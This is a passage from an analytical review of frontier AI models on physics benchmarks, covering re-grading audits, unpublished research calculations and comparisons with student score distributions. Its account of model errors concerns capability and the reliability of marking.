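The HLE-Physics result depends heavily on the auditors' decision to drop 86 of 202 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 96 correct answers per run before the correction and about 91 after it, but its percentage rose because the number of questions fell. The model had already answered 104 of the 116 remaining questions acceptably at least once in the audit run, which makes a high score on them less surprising.

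Ansari and colleagues reply that in many cases the model had solved the problem correctly and the reference solution was wrong, so the dropped questions were not just the ones it couldn't do. This is a fair point, but they do not count those cases. With all 86 dropped questions repaired and put back, the model would score 45% if it failed them all and 88% if it solved them all. On PHYBench, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, where the other large increases occurred, the score would still be at least 24 points above the original even if the model failed every dropped question.

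Reviewing only rejected answers creates another bias, because any wrong answers the grader accepted still count as correct. Experts checked everything in CMT-Benchmark, and the results suggest that questions with accepted answers are often faulty too. GPT-5.6 Sol originally solved 36 of the 50 questions at least once. Thirty questions were faulty, so at least 16 of those had an accepted answer, which an audit of rejections alone would have missed. A model can still answer a faulty question correctly, for instance by guessing the missing assumption. If 5% of the accepted answers in the corrected runs were wrong, the score would fall from 78.7% to about 75% on HLE-Physics and from 90.2% to about 86% on PHYBench.

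The reviewers could also have been too lenient towards the model. The physics PhD students who reviewed the 250 rejected answers saw a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have influenced them. Two people reviewed 196 of the answers and agreed on 71%. In 34 of the 56 disagreements, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the grader, so neither blamed the model. In the other 22, they disagreed about whether the model was at fault.

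A third reviewer settled all 22 disagreements. If all of them had gone against the model, the number of model errors among the 250 rejections would have risen from 12 to at most 34, or 14%. The effect on HLE-Physics could be larger. In 13 of its cases, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model. Putting all 13 questions back and counting them as failures would lower the corrected score to about 71%. Reviewers who agreed could also both be wrong if the AI-written review misled them, and 54 cases had only one reviewer.

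A single expert handled each question in CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, and the project team then looked over the result. The experts were supposed to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution. They could use AI tools if they verified the results themselves, so an expert and the model might occasionally have made the same mistake. Each of the 54 corrected CritPt challenges is worth almost two percentage points, so five shared mistakes could have inflated GPT-5.6 Sol's score by up to nine points, which would still leave it near 78%.

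Repairs might also have made some questions easier. Ansari and colleagues say they only corrected errors or added assumptions that the answer required, but acknowledge that this took judgement. On CritPt any such effect would be small, because the model scored only five points higher on the repaired version than on the unrepaired one.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol still missed

The corrected benchmarks contain 462 questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol got fewer than two of its four attempts right on 45 of them. Nineteen of these were on HLE-Physics, and each of the other benchmarks had three to six. Ansari and colleagues describe three recurring patterns but give only a few examples and do not count how often each pattern occurs.

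Sometimes the model worked out everything it needed and then answered a different but related question. One problem asks for the sum of the symmetry factors of three diagrams from quantum field theory. In all four attempts, the model correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192, but reported 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128, or about 0.09. Physicists normally divide each diagram's contribution by its symmetry factor, so sums of reciprocals are common in the literature, and the model may have followed that convention. In all four attempts at another problem, about sodium light passing through two slits, the model used the wavelength that the question specifically excluded.

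In other cases it overlooked a possibility that the question allowed. One CMT-Benchmark question includes a claim that a certain system is superconducting, which the model accepted in all four attempts. The system's electrons can form pairs, which superconductivity usually requires, but the question allows the hopping strength t to be zero. In that case electrons cannot move between sites, so the material cannot superconduct. In all four attempts at a CritPt challenge, the model left out the complex phases of certain parameters, which can change the sign of the result. These failures resemble o3-mini's mistake on the textbook problem about circular motion, where it considered a quarter turn but not three-quarters of a turn.

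The model also applied correct results where their conditions did not hold, as with the exploding projectile. On another HLE-Physics question, three of four attempts took an extra minus sign from a published paper. The paper is correct, but it calculates a slightly different quantity.

Calculation slips usually differ between attempts. A model with an independent 10% chance of a slip on each attempt would fail four times in a row on only one question in 10,000. In most of these examples the model made the same mistake in all four attempts, so taking the most common answer would not have helped. Algebra software would not have caught the mistakes either, because the calculations were often correct. To find them, the model would have had to reread the question, try extreme values such as t = 0, or check the conditions of the rule it was using. Tools did not reduce conceptual errors on *PHYRD*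 either.

Some of the 45 failures may still be due to errors in the benchmarks. On HLE-Physics, the model persistently missed 19 of the questions the auditors kept, but they had reviewed only 12 of the kept questions, so at least seven of the 19 were outside the original review. So were at least two of the six on UGPhysics. Ansari and colleagues looked at all 45 afterwards, but do not report checking the reference solutions for the unreviewed questions as thoroughly as the others.

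### Older claims that models trail experts

The audit weakens the claim that the strongest models of 2026 trail experts on well-posed problems, because much of the evidence for that claim is low scores on benchmarks like these. GPT-5.6 Sol originally scored 26.5% on PHYBench, far below the 61.9% that Peking University students averaged in 2025. Its score was even lower than the 36.9% Gemini 2.5 Pro got that year, which should have raised doubts about the marking.

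The corrected 90.2% does not show that the model beats those students by 28 points, because nobody has re-marked the students' answers or given the students the corrected questions. Some students may have lost marks because a reference solution was wrong or because a program failed to recognise an equivalent formula. Their average also covers problems from the whole set of 500, while the model's score comes from 87 of the 100 problems whose solutions are public.

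The size of the students' lead over the models of early 2025 is also uncertain. Those models were weaker, so more of their answers marked wrong probably were wrong, but the same program marked their answers. A fair comparison would need experts to mark the students' original answer sheets and the models' old answers against the corrected solutions.

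## Unpublished research calculations: testing without a published answer

GPT-5.6 Sol scored high after the Yale-led re-grading, but the questions had been online for months or longer, so it is unclear how much of its success came from memory. A more direct test is to ask for unpublished results, as Chandra and colleagues did in October 2026 with TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 theoretical physics calculations.

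### Problems from physicists' notes

The project grew out of a problem that Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, gave a leading AI model in May 2026. He had solved the problem but never published the solution. The model got it wrong but did better than Raju expected, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). It reached the answer after a few hints, according to *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), from the Chinese science outlet 返朴.

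Raju and a colleague then asked specialists for the hardest problems they could think of in their fields. Each problem had to relate to current research and have a known answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Some contributors used results from their research notes. More often, they changed the parameters of a calculation in one of their recent papers, so that the published answer gave no clue to the new one. The contributor could rerun existing code, but anyone else would have to find the paper, reconstruct the method and adapt it. Supervisors often give such exercises to new graduate students.

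Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because they apply known techniques to new cases. The answers are new and sometimes publishable, but none is a breakthrough. The researchers kept problems that models could already solve, which avoids the low scores built into benchmarks that select for models' failures.

Comparing formulas had caused many grading errors on older benchmarks, so the researchers converted the answers to numbers wherever they could. One contributor asked for the rate at which axions, a type of hypothetical particle, turn into photons inside a solid. The final version specifies the properties of the solid and the speed of the axions, then asks for the rate at two axion masses. The researchers also supplied some irrelevant quantities, which makes it harder to infer the formula from the list of inputs. An agent could still get credit for a flawed argument,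 but most of these numbers would be very hard to reach by luck.

### The black-string problem

One problem is to calculate the Page time of a black string, a black hole stretched along an extra direction. The Page time is when the entropy of the black hole's radiation stops growing. Physicists calculate this entropy from the area of a surface in the surrounding space-time, and this problem has two candidate surfaces. One passes through the black hole's horizon, and its area grows with time. The other ends on a brane, a kind of boundary, and its area stays constant. The smaller area gives the entropy, so the Page time is when the growing area equals the constant one.

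The expected solution has four steps:

1. Find a 2020 paper that solves a similar problem in five-dimensional space-time.
2. Adapt its equations to four dimensions.
3. Solve the new equations numerically. Some terms become infinite at the end points, so the solver needs an approximate solution near each end. It then guesses a missing starting value, follows the solution across, and adjusts the guess until the far end fits.
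4. Compare the two areas and find the time at which they are equal.

Raju, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, needed about a day to adapt the calculation. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern AI agents, only a few other experts could have solved the problem, and that they would have needed several days.

The paper's formulas give the wrong answer in four dimensions, so remembering or finding the paper is not enough to solve the problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used those formulas when they had web access. Without web access, they and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash calculated the lengths of curves instead of the areas of surfaces. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved the problem, both with and without web access.

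### Scores with and without the web

All five agents could write and run programs. Each tried every problem once with web search and once without, and had eight hours for most problems. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals calculated from the number of correct answers. These intervals are a rough guide to how well each agent would do on a large set of similar problems.

| Agent | Solved with web, out of 50 | Solved without web, out of 50 |
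|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 (90–99.6%) | 46 (81–97%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 (81–97%) | 46 (81–97%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 (54–79%) | 31 (48–74%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 (40–67%) | 25 (37–63%) |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 (29–56%) | 26 (39–65%) |

GPT-6 Astra and Opus are clearly ahead of the other three models, but a single run cannot show whether GPT-6 Astra is better than Opus. The table also does not rank the companies' best systems, because the Gemini and DeepSeek models are lighter "Flash" versions.

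Web access made little difference. GPT-6 Astra failed three problems without web access that it solved with it, and wrongly rejected two of them as impossible. If access had no effect, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. Opus had the same total with and without access but failed two different problems in each run. On one problem, it used starting conditions from a related paper instead of those in the question, but only when it had web access.

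GLM's higher score without the web comes mostly from four linked problems about the electronic structure of materials. It solved all four without the web but failed all four with it because of an early sign error. On the other 46 problems, it solved 21 with the web and 22 without. The intervals somewhat understate the uncertainty because they don't account for linked problems like these.

GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem with web access, and Opus cost $4.81.

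### Wrong reference solutions and one unsolved problem

When the full set was ready, GPT-6 Astra appeared to score nearly 90%, according to Kagan-Kans. Chandra and colleagues then asked the contributors about several problems the model seemed to have failed, and found subtle errors in the human solutions. In each case, the corrected solution matched the model's answer. If these corrections explain the whole rise to 98%, about five of the specialists' 50 original solutions were wrong.

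This check, like much of the Yale audit, covered only answers initially marked wrong, so it could not catch mistakes that the model and the contributor shared. Some contributors had used AI tools on their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

The one problem that no agent solved runs in the opposite direction from the others. It shows a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it, with at most five terms and no derivative above first order. The contributor had started from this equation:

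f′(t) = D^(1/5) f(t) − 5 D^(1/3) f(t) + 500 f(t − 1) + 550

Here D^(1/5) and D^(1/3) are fractional derivatives, which depend on all of the curve's earlier values, and f(t − 1) is the curve's value one unit of time earlier. Before t = 0 the curve has the constant value −1.1. The delayed term is therefore −550 during the first unit of time, which cancels the 550 at the end of the equation, and the curve stays close to zero before it starts to climb.

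Drawing the curve from the equation is much easier than finding the equation from the curve. Most readers would also take "differential equation" to exclude delays and fractional derivatives. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may seem unfair, but kept it because researchers sometimes have to relax their assumptions to explain data. Other equations also fit the curve, so the problem is not well-posed in the usual sense. Chandra and colleagues would have accepted any equation that fitted well. GPT-6 Astra solved the other 49 problems. In a separate chat, it guessed that this equation needed fractional derivatives and a delay, but did not find the right numbers.

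### Memorised methods and new answers

Chandra and colleagues infer from the small effect of web access that the models have memorised much of the theoretical physics literature. The best evidence comes from problems that depend on a particular paper. In one, the task is to find the two lowest allowed frequencies of a field in a space-time described in a 2016 paper, using that paper's notation. A person could not start without looking up the paper, but GPT-6 Astra and Opus both solved the problem without web access. They probably remembered the paper, since they could hardly have rederived its notation as they might a standard formula.

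This kind of memory does not supply the answer, because the answer was not in the literature. In the black-string problem, a model that recalls the 2020 paper has equations for the wrong number of dimensions and must still complete the remaining steps. Recall therefore helps with application here, much as remembering the fringe formula helps a student solve the slit problem. This fits the finding by Ruis and colleagues that training documents showing a method influence a model's answers to many different questions.

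Contamination is unlikely to explain the scores, but the researchers cannot rule it out. As far as they know, none of the answers was public during the test, though one later appeared in a paper. Contributors who used AI tools may have exposed some material to the companies that train the models.

*Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, an earlier benchmark by Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025), shows how a model can fail when it relies on memory without adapting what it remembers. It tested models on 57 problems at five levels of difficulty, with answers that could not easily be found online. Models wrote each answer as a short computer program, and the researchers checked its outputs on test inputs against the correct outputs. The table shows average accuracy over five attempts (mean@5) at four of the levels.

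| Model | Undergraduate (%) | Easy graduate (%) | Graduate (%) | Research (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97 | 76 | 34 | 18 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 87 | 57 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98 | 76 | 49 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 86 | 25 | 9 | 0 |

When the intermediate steps were too complicated, the reasoning models often stopped calculating and gave a result from the literature. They wrote phrases such as "a short calculation shows" in place of the missing steps. One problem asked how a heavy particle changes the magnetism of another particle. Its equations included an extra factor of 1/√2 in the strength of the interaction, but the model used the standard result, which lacks that factor. The effect depends on the square of the strength, so leaving out the factor makes the heavy particle's contribution twice as large as it should be.

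The rise from 18% in February 2025 to 98% in October 2026 is only a rough measure of the models' progress. TPBench had only 11 research problems, so each was worth about nine percentage points, and the models in its main test worked without tools. But the newer problems were probably harder. Chung and colleagues thought a good graduate student could easily solve most of their research problems, while the TheoPhysEval problems would typically take a world expert up to a day. Better models and tools must therefore account for most of the rise.

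### Expert time as the human comparison

No physicist took TheoPhysEval as an exam, so there are no human scores to compare with GPT-6 Astra's. The human comparison is instead the time a specialist would need for a problem, which indicates how much work the problem takes but not how often specialists would get it right. Most of these times are estimates, whereas METR timed people on many of its software tasks.

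Testing one group of physicists on all 50 problems would not help much, because each physicist's score would mainly reflect how narrow modern specialisms are. The topics range from bacteria and glass to quantum gravity, so Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the problems.

The accuracy of the contributors' original solutions is the closest thing to a human score. If about five of those solutions were wrong, the contributors got roughly 90% right on problems they had chosen themselves, often with their own code available. This supports the researchers' conclusion that the best agents now calculate as well as world experts, even in specialised areas, but it does not show what share of physicists the agents would outperform.

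### From set problems to research

Raju does not plan a second edition. In an interview reported by the Chinese science outlet 果壳 in *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), he said that well-defined calculations that people can do are close to their limit as a test. Harder questions are open research problems with no known answers to mark against.

Ansari and colleagues applied agent systems to several open problems in theoretical physics. Systems of this kind had solved open conjectures in mathematics, but these agents made considerably less progress on the physics problems and had not fully solved any of them by September 2026.

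In October, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) published *OpenProblemBench*, a larger test with 46 open problems in mathematics and 36 in physics. Agents had up to 12 hours per problem and no web access. Four language models judged the submissions. On average, they credited GPT-6 Astra with solving 14.0% of the problems, and no other system with more than about 7%. GPT-6 Astra's count varied considerably by judge, from 9 to 15 solutions, and the highest count came from a judge that is also an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

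Partial progress was far more common. On average, the judges rated 84% of GPT-6 Astra's submissions as either solved or a substantial advance. One problem concerns Linus Pauling's estimate of the disorder that remains in some materials at absolute zero, applied to abstract networks. The task is to determine whether the estimate's error vanishes as each point gains more connections, whatever the network's size. Qwen3.8-Max proved that the error vanishes, but only when the number of connections is tied to the network's size. GPT-6 Astra found a bound that holds for any size, and all four judges accepted its solution.

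AI has also settled some open questions that have a precise mathematical form. In November, OpenAI's 1,147-page proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists mathematically passed expert review. The theory underlies modern particle physics, and 果壳 notes that physicists had already assumed the result. 返朴 reports that Anthropic's Claude has solved an open problem about black holes, but that AI has not led a major physics discovery.

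In all these cases, the agents received a question that someone had already chosen and stated precisely. According to Anthropic (2026), the work was divided similarly for a result on particle scattering that OpenAI announced in February. People identified the problem, and the model simplified and generalised the formulas. Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation comes late in a physicist's work, after someone has built a theory, asked a worthwhile question about it, and turned that question into something calculable. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher looks for a simpler problem that is still interesting.

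In their experience, agents are not good at changing direction in this way. When asked to suggest new problems, agents tend to focus on details that physicists find uninteresting. Sous similarly found that agents on research projects drift, forget results they have already established, and often struggle to find the next useful step. These are physicists' impressions, not measurements, and Chandra and colleagues note that other researchers may have had different experiences.

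The benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026) sets a task closer to research. An agent receives a published paper with its code and data, and must write a follow-up paper on an open problem. Graders assess the scientific content and integrity of the work. The benchmark still supplies the starting paper and the problem, so it leaves out many of the choices a researcher makes.

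## What a model's place in a student score distribution means

Unlike research calculations, national exams have hundreds of thousands of human test-takers, so it is easy to find out how many of them a model would beat. The result can mislead because a small difference in marks can produce a large difference in rank, and equal marks can come from very different answers. A model's rank also depends on which group of people it is compared with.

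### From marks to percentiles

The 2022 Vietnamese physics exam had 40 questions worth a quarter of a mark each. Dao and colleagues report how many candidates got each score, which is enough to calculate the percentiles below.

| Mark out of 10 | Correct answers | Candidates with a lower mark (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 20 | 12 |
| 6.0 | 24 | 26 |
| 7.0 | 28 | 49 |
| 8.0 | 32 | 77 |
| 9.0 | 36 | 96 |
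| 10.0 | 40 | 99.95 |

A test-taker who goes from 6.0 to 8.0 by answering eight more questions correctly passes 51% of all candidates. The same improvement moves a test-taker past only 4% of candidates when it is from 2.0 to 4.0, and past 23% when it is from 8.0 to 10.0. A series of models that each solved a few more questions than the last would therefore seem to make little progress, then overtake most students quickly, then slow down again.

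ChatGPT's mark of 6.50 on the 2022 sample paper corresponds to the 37th percentile, and BingChat's 6.75 to the 43rd. One question separates them.

A mark's percentile also depends on how ties are counted. About 7% of candidates scored exactly 7.25, and that mark is at the 56th percentile if only lower marks count and the 64th if equal marks count as well.

Luck has a larger effect. Suppose a test-taker has a 65% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others. The expected score is 26 out of 40, or 6.5 marks, and the standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is

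√(40 × 0.65 × 0.35) ≈ 3 questions

A score of 23 correct answers, one standard deviation below the average, is at the 22nd percentile, and a score of 29, one standard deviation above, is at the 56th. About a quarter of attempts would fall outside this range. The standard deviation of the candidates' scores was 5.8 questions, so luck alone can move a single result about half as far as the typical difference between candidates.

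A standard deviation of three questions is the maximum for a test-taker who averages 65%. If the chance of a correct answer were 95% on half the questions and 35% on the other half, the average would be the same but the standard deviation would fall to 2.3 questions. Running a model many times and averaging its marks removes most of this random variation, but not the effect of which exam paper was chosen.

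### Equal totals from different answers

Two invented test-takers show how much a total can hide. Each answers 26 questions correctly, gets 6.5 marks and beats 37% of the candidates.

| Level | Questions | Test-taker A | Test-taker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Comprehension | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Application and high application | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 40 | 26 | 26 |

Test-taker A knows the formulas but does no better than random guessing on the application questions. Test-taker B can solve long problems but has forgotten half the definitions. A teacher would give them different advice, and an engineer who needed help with a calculation would much prefer B.

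A test-taker can rank high through recall. Answering the first 30 questions correctly earns 7.5 marks, and two lucky guesses on the last ten would raise that to 8.0, which is more than 77% of candidates scored. A high percentile on this exam is therefore weak evidence that a test-taker can solve multi-step problems.

### Ability and difficulty

Exam designers have a more careful way of analysing scores, called item response theory. "Item" is their word for a question. The theory treats the chance of a correct answer as a function of the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024) applies the basic version to people and AI systems together:

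P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability and b the difficulty, both measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher, and falls to 12% when ability is two units lower.

Two further numbers make the formula more realistic:

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

*Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) includes a discrimination parameter, a, in its model, which sets how sharply a question separates strong from weak test-takers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a lower limit, c, which allows for guessing. On a four-option question whose difficulty is two units above the test-taker's ability, setting c = 0.25 raises the chance of a correct answer from 12% to 34%.

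Both formulas give each test-taker a single ability, which makes some sets of answers much more likely than others. Take a test-taker with θ = 0, an easy question with b = −2 and a hard one with b = 2. Under the basic formula, the chance of solving the easy question and missing the hard one is 78%. The chance of the reverse is 1.4%, although both results total one correct answer.

The basic version gives two people with the same total on the same questions the same ability estimate, whichever questions they solved, so test-takers A and B would still get equal estimates. This is reasonable for a group whose members find roughly the same questions hard. But B's answers would be very surprising if the application questions were as hard for B as for most students.

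The theory also can't give a definite estimate of ability from a perfect score. A perfect score becomes more likely as ability increases, so the best estimate is infinite. This is a practical problem in late 2026, when leading models get full marks on many school exams.

### Questions that suit one group

A question shows differential item functioning if equally able people from two groups have different chances of solving it. Test designers normally look for this between groups of students. For example, a mathematics question with complicated wording may be unfairly hard for students who are still learning the language.

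In 2026, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, treated people and chatbots as the two groups. They measured ability on each question by the rest score R, the number of correct answers to all the other questions, and fitted this formula:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

Here G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, the chance of success depends only on ability. If β₂ is −1.39 and β₃ is zero, being a chatbot divides the odds of success by four. A student with an 80% chance has odds of 4 to 1, so an equally able chatbot would have odds of 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. If β₃ is not zero, the gap changes with ability.

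One of their two tests was a chemistry diagnostic with 22 multiple-choice questions, which 931 high-school students had taken. Six chatbots, an older and a newer model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, answered it repeatedly. Averaged over the published results for each question, students got 71% right and chatbots 76%, a difference of about one question. The totals are close, but many of the individual results are not:

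| Question | Students (%) | Chatbots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 17: conservation of mass in a whole system | 48 | 98 |
| 16: concentration after several changes to a solution | 43 | 92 |
| 6: diagrams of particles in solution | 92 | 48 |
| 14: from gas volume to mass in several steps | 83 | 46 |
| 15: ratios of gas volumes | 78 | 37 |

The average gap on a single question was 26 percentage points, five times the gap in the totals. Chatbots did better on 14 questions and students on 8. The regression flagged 10 of the 22 questions. To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times, and found that the flag on question 5 was unreliable. On the second test, from a university entrance exam, the method flagged 10 of 40 questions and gave no false alarms.

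Two chemistry experts then examined the flagged questions and attributed the chatbots' failures to diagrams, subtle wording and long procedures. In question 15, for instance, the solver has to realise that volumes measured under the same conditions are proportional to the amounts of gas. But question 16 also takes several steps, and chatbots did far better on it than students, so length alone cannot explain the pattern.

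The study's set-up may explain some of the pattern. Zeinfeld and colleagues asked the chatbots only for a list of final answers, so models that do not reason internally could not write out the working that helps with linked steps. They also combined older and newer models, whose scores differed so much that the combined distribution has two peaks. The table therefore does not describe any single chatbot, and a profile of the newest ones alone might look quite different.

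Which questions are hard for models varies even between languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found differential item functioning between English and other languages in 32% of questions on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 48% on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems.

### Recognising a model by its answers

If models and students tend to miss different questions, the pattern of right and wrong answers might show whether a student or a chatbot took the exam. Strugatski and Alexandron (2024), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, tested this as a way to detect cheating. They used person-fit statistics, which compare a test-taker's answers with the order of difficulty for the whole group.

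The simplest measure, G, counts the pairs of questions in which the test-taker missed the easier one and solved the harder one. For example, if a test-taker solves only the three easiest of five questions, G is 0. If they solve only the three hardest, each of the two missed questions forms a pair with each of the three solved ones, so G is 6, the maximum.

ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each took a chemistry test and a university entrance test 20 times. In all 24 comparisons (three chatbots, two tests and four measures), the chatbots' answers departed further from the expected order than the students' did, by much more than chance would explain. The chatbots also differed from one another, so they shared no single pattern to look for.

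The 20 runs come from one model with the same strengths and weaknesses each time, so they are not equivalent to 20 independent students. The result is well supported for these three models but is weak evidence about later ones. Strugatski and Alexandron also found that the method depends on how many papers in the group come from chatbots, because answers shared by many papers no longer look unusual. Florida State University's *New FSU research shows statistical analysis can detect when ChatGPT is used* describes an earlier method that relied on similar differences in general chemistry exams.

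A model that answers nearly every question correctly makes too few errors to show much of a pattern. Someone who misses one of 40 questions can have a G of at most 39, and many excellent students also carelessly miss an easy question.

### The Force Concept Inventory

In physics, the most detailed evidence of this kind comes from the Force Concept Inventory, which has 30 multiple-choice questions on mechanics and requires almost no calculation. The wrong options match common misconceptions, such as the idea that a moving object must have a force pushing it along.

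In early 2023, ChatGPT could not read pictures, so West described some of the diagrams in words and left out seven questions that could not be converted this way. The GPT-3.5 version answered 15 of the remaining 23 correctly, which is 65% of the questions it received, or 50% of the whole test. The median among 415 students at the end of a mechanics course was 56%, so ChatGPT scored above the median student if the seven omitted questions are excluded and below if they are counted as wrong.

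West leaves open whether to count the seven diagram questions as failures or exclude them. Counting them makes sense if reading a diagram is part of understanding physics. If the aim is to test mechanics alone, it makes sense to exclude them, but then the students' median should also cover only the other 23 questions, and West's covers all 30.

GPT-4 got 22 of the 23 questions right, which is 96% of those questions and 73% of the full test. The question it missed was about pushing a box, and its answer would have been correct if air resistance mattered. When West told it to ignore air resistance, it chose the right option.

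Results from later in 2023 suggest that the missing questions were harder for the model than the rest. Kieser, Wulff and colleagues (2023), in *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT*, wrote descriptions for all the diagrams and gave GPT-4 the whole test 14 times. It averaged 83%. Their results by question work out to an average of about 92% on the 23 questions West had used and 55% on the seven he had left out. Awkward descriptions of complicated diagrams may have caused some of the errors.

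GPT-4's 83% average was also spread very unevenly across the questions. It solved 19 questions in every run, question 20 in none and question 8 in only two. Its total score therefore varied little, with a standard deviation of 1.3 questions, compared with 2.1 for a test-taker who had an 83% chance on every question. Repeating the test would give a precise average, but that average would not show that the model never solved question 20.

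GPT-3.5 sometimes chose the correct answer but explained it with incorrect physics. West judged that 10 of its 15 correct answers had flawless explanations, while the other five each contained at least one false statement. In one question, which 57% of the students got wrong, a rocket drifting through space fires its engine sideways. GPT-3.5 correctly chose that the rocket speeds up, but added that it would move in a circle, a mistake few students would make.

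Another question is about where a ball goes when the string swinging it in a circle breaks. GPT-3.5 gave the correct rule, that the ball leaves along a tangent, a straight line in its direction of motion at that moment. It then gave the wrong path for a ball moving north, a curve to the west. GPT-4 solved the written version reliably.

Newer models had trouble with a pictured version. Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, drew five paths and asked 17 combinations of models and settings 40 times each to choose one. Almost every reply mentioned the tangent, but many chose the wrong path. GPT-5 was right 37.5% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting, 52.5% at the next, and about 80% at the two highest. GPT-5-mini chose the same wrong path in 87.5% of attempts at its highest setting.

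GPT-5's setting affected its answers even on a question without a picture. In that question, a basketball rolls down a ramp one metre high, and the solver chooses its final speed. The best answer, 3.4 m/s, treats the ball as hollow, while 3.7 m/s treats it as solid and 4.4 m/s ignores rolling. GPT-5 chose 3.4 m/s in 2.5% of attempts at the lowest setting and 100% at the two highest. A comparison between GPT-5 and students therefore means very little unless it gives the setting.

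### Models that imitate students

Because human test-takers are expensive to recruit, researchers have tried to create a score distribution by telling a model to answer like a student. Kieser and colleagues asked GPT-4 to take the Force Concept Inventory as a tenth-grader and as an engineering student. It averaged 24.3 correct answers in both roles and 24.9 without a role. The differences were not statistically significant.

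Telling GPT-4 to adopt a particular misconception worked better, though its scores varied widely depending on the misconception. When told to believe that the stronger object in a collision exerts the greater force, it failed almost every question, including many on other topics. When told to believe that a real outward force acts on rotating objects, it scored about as well as it did without any misconception. Students usually apply their wrong ideas less consistently than GPT-4 applied the first one, but those ideas usually lower their scores more than the second one lowered GPT-4's.

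The paper also compares GPT-4 with 121 real engineering students, but reports their average as 14%. Guessing among five options would give an average of 20%, so the figure is probably a mistake, and the comparison is best ignored.

*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a study outside physics, found that imitated answers can also be too regular. Answers about mobile-device skills were more regular than the statistical model predicts in 53% of the LLM-written records and 37% of the human ones. For computer skills, the figures were closer, at 43% and 38%. Simulated students therefore cannot replace a reference population.

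### Concept tests in 35 languages

The Force Concept Inventory is one of many such tests. In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o screenshots of 54 of them, covering topics from mechanics to quantum physics and astronomy. The set included translations in 35 languages, though many tests existed in only a few. The model answered each question three times.

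GPT-4o averaged 71% in English, with scores ranging from 27% on a test of ray optics to 97% on two others. It beat the published student average in 69% of the comparisons, counting each language separately. Kortemeyer and colleagues point out that these tests are designed to produce student averages of around 50%, so beating the average broadly means getting more than half the questions right. In nearly every case, some students did better than GPT-4o.

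Pictures again made a large difference when the solver had to read them. GPT-4o scored 81% on questions without pictures, 79% on questions with a picture but all the necessary information in the text, and 49% on questions that required reading the picture. The first two scores are close, which suggests that unneeded pictures did little harm.

Whether GPT-4o beat the average student on the Force Concept Inventory could depend on the language of the test. Two published student averages are 56% and 66%. GPT-4o scored above both averages in Portuguese and Polish (74%), between them in Chinese (57%), and below them in Hebrew (50%). In Punjabi it scored 20%, no better than guessing. The prompt was always in English, which may have made the test harder in some of the other languages.

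Laboratory skills were the only subject in which GPT-4o scored below the students, but the evidence is limited. Only one of the two laboratory tests has a published student average, which is 39%. GPT-4o scored 33% on that test in English and 40% in Spanish.

Its mistakes were mostly not random. When it got a question wrong all three times, it gave the same wrong answer each time in 53% of cases, compared with about 6% if it had picked randomly among four wrong options. In other languages, it got 18% of the questions it had failed three times in English right, compared with 82% of those it had solved three times. Like GPT-4 a year earlier, it had stable strengths and weaknesses that a total score does not show.

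### The people in the comparison

The best-known dispute about a model's percentile is from law. OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023 with the news that it had passed the American bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer, at about the 90th percentile. Its score was 297. Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, kept that score and changed the people it was compared with:

| Reference population | Whole exam (percentile) | Essays (percentile) |
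|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | about 90th | – |
| Test-takers in a recent July | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Many people who take the bar exam in February failed it the previous July, and they tend to score lower than first-time test-takers. In the New York State Bar Association article *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez recommends comparing GPT-4 with first-time test-takers, or with those who passed if the aim is to measure it against practising lawyers.

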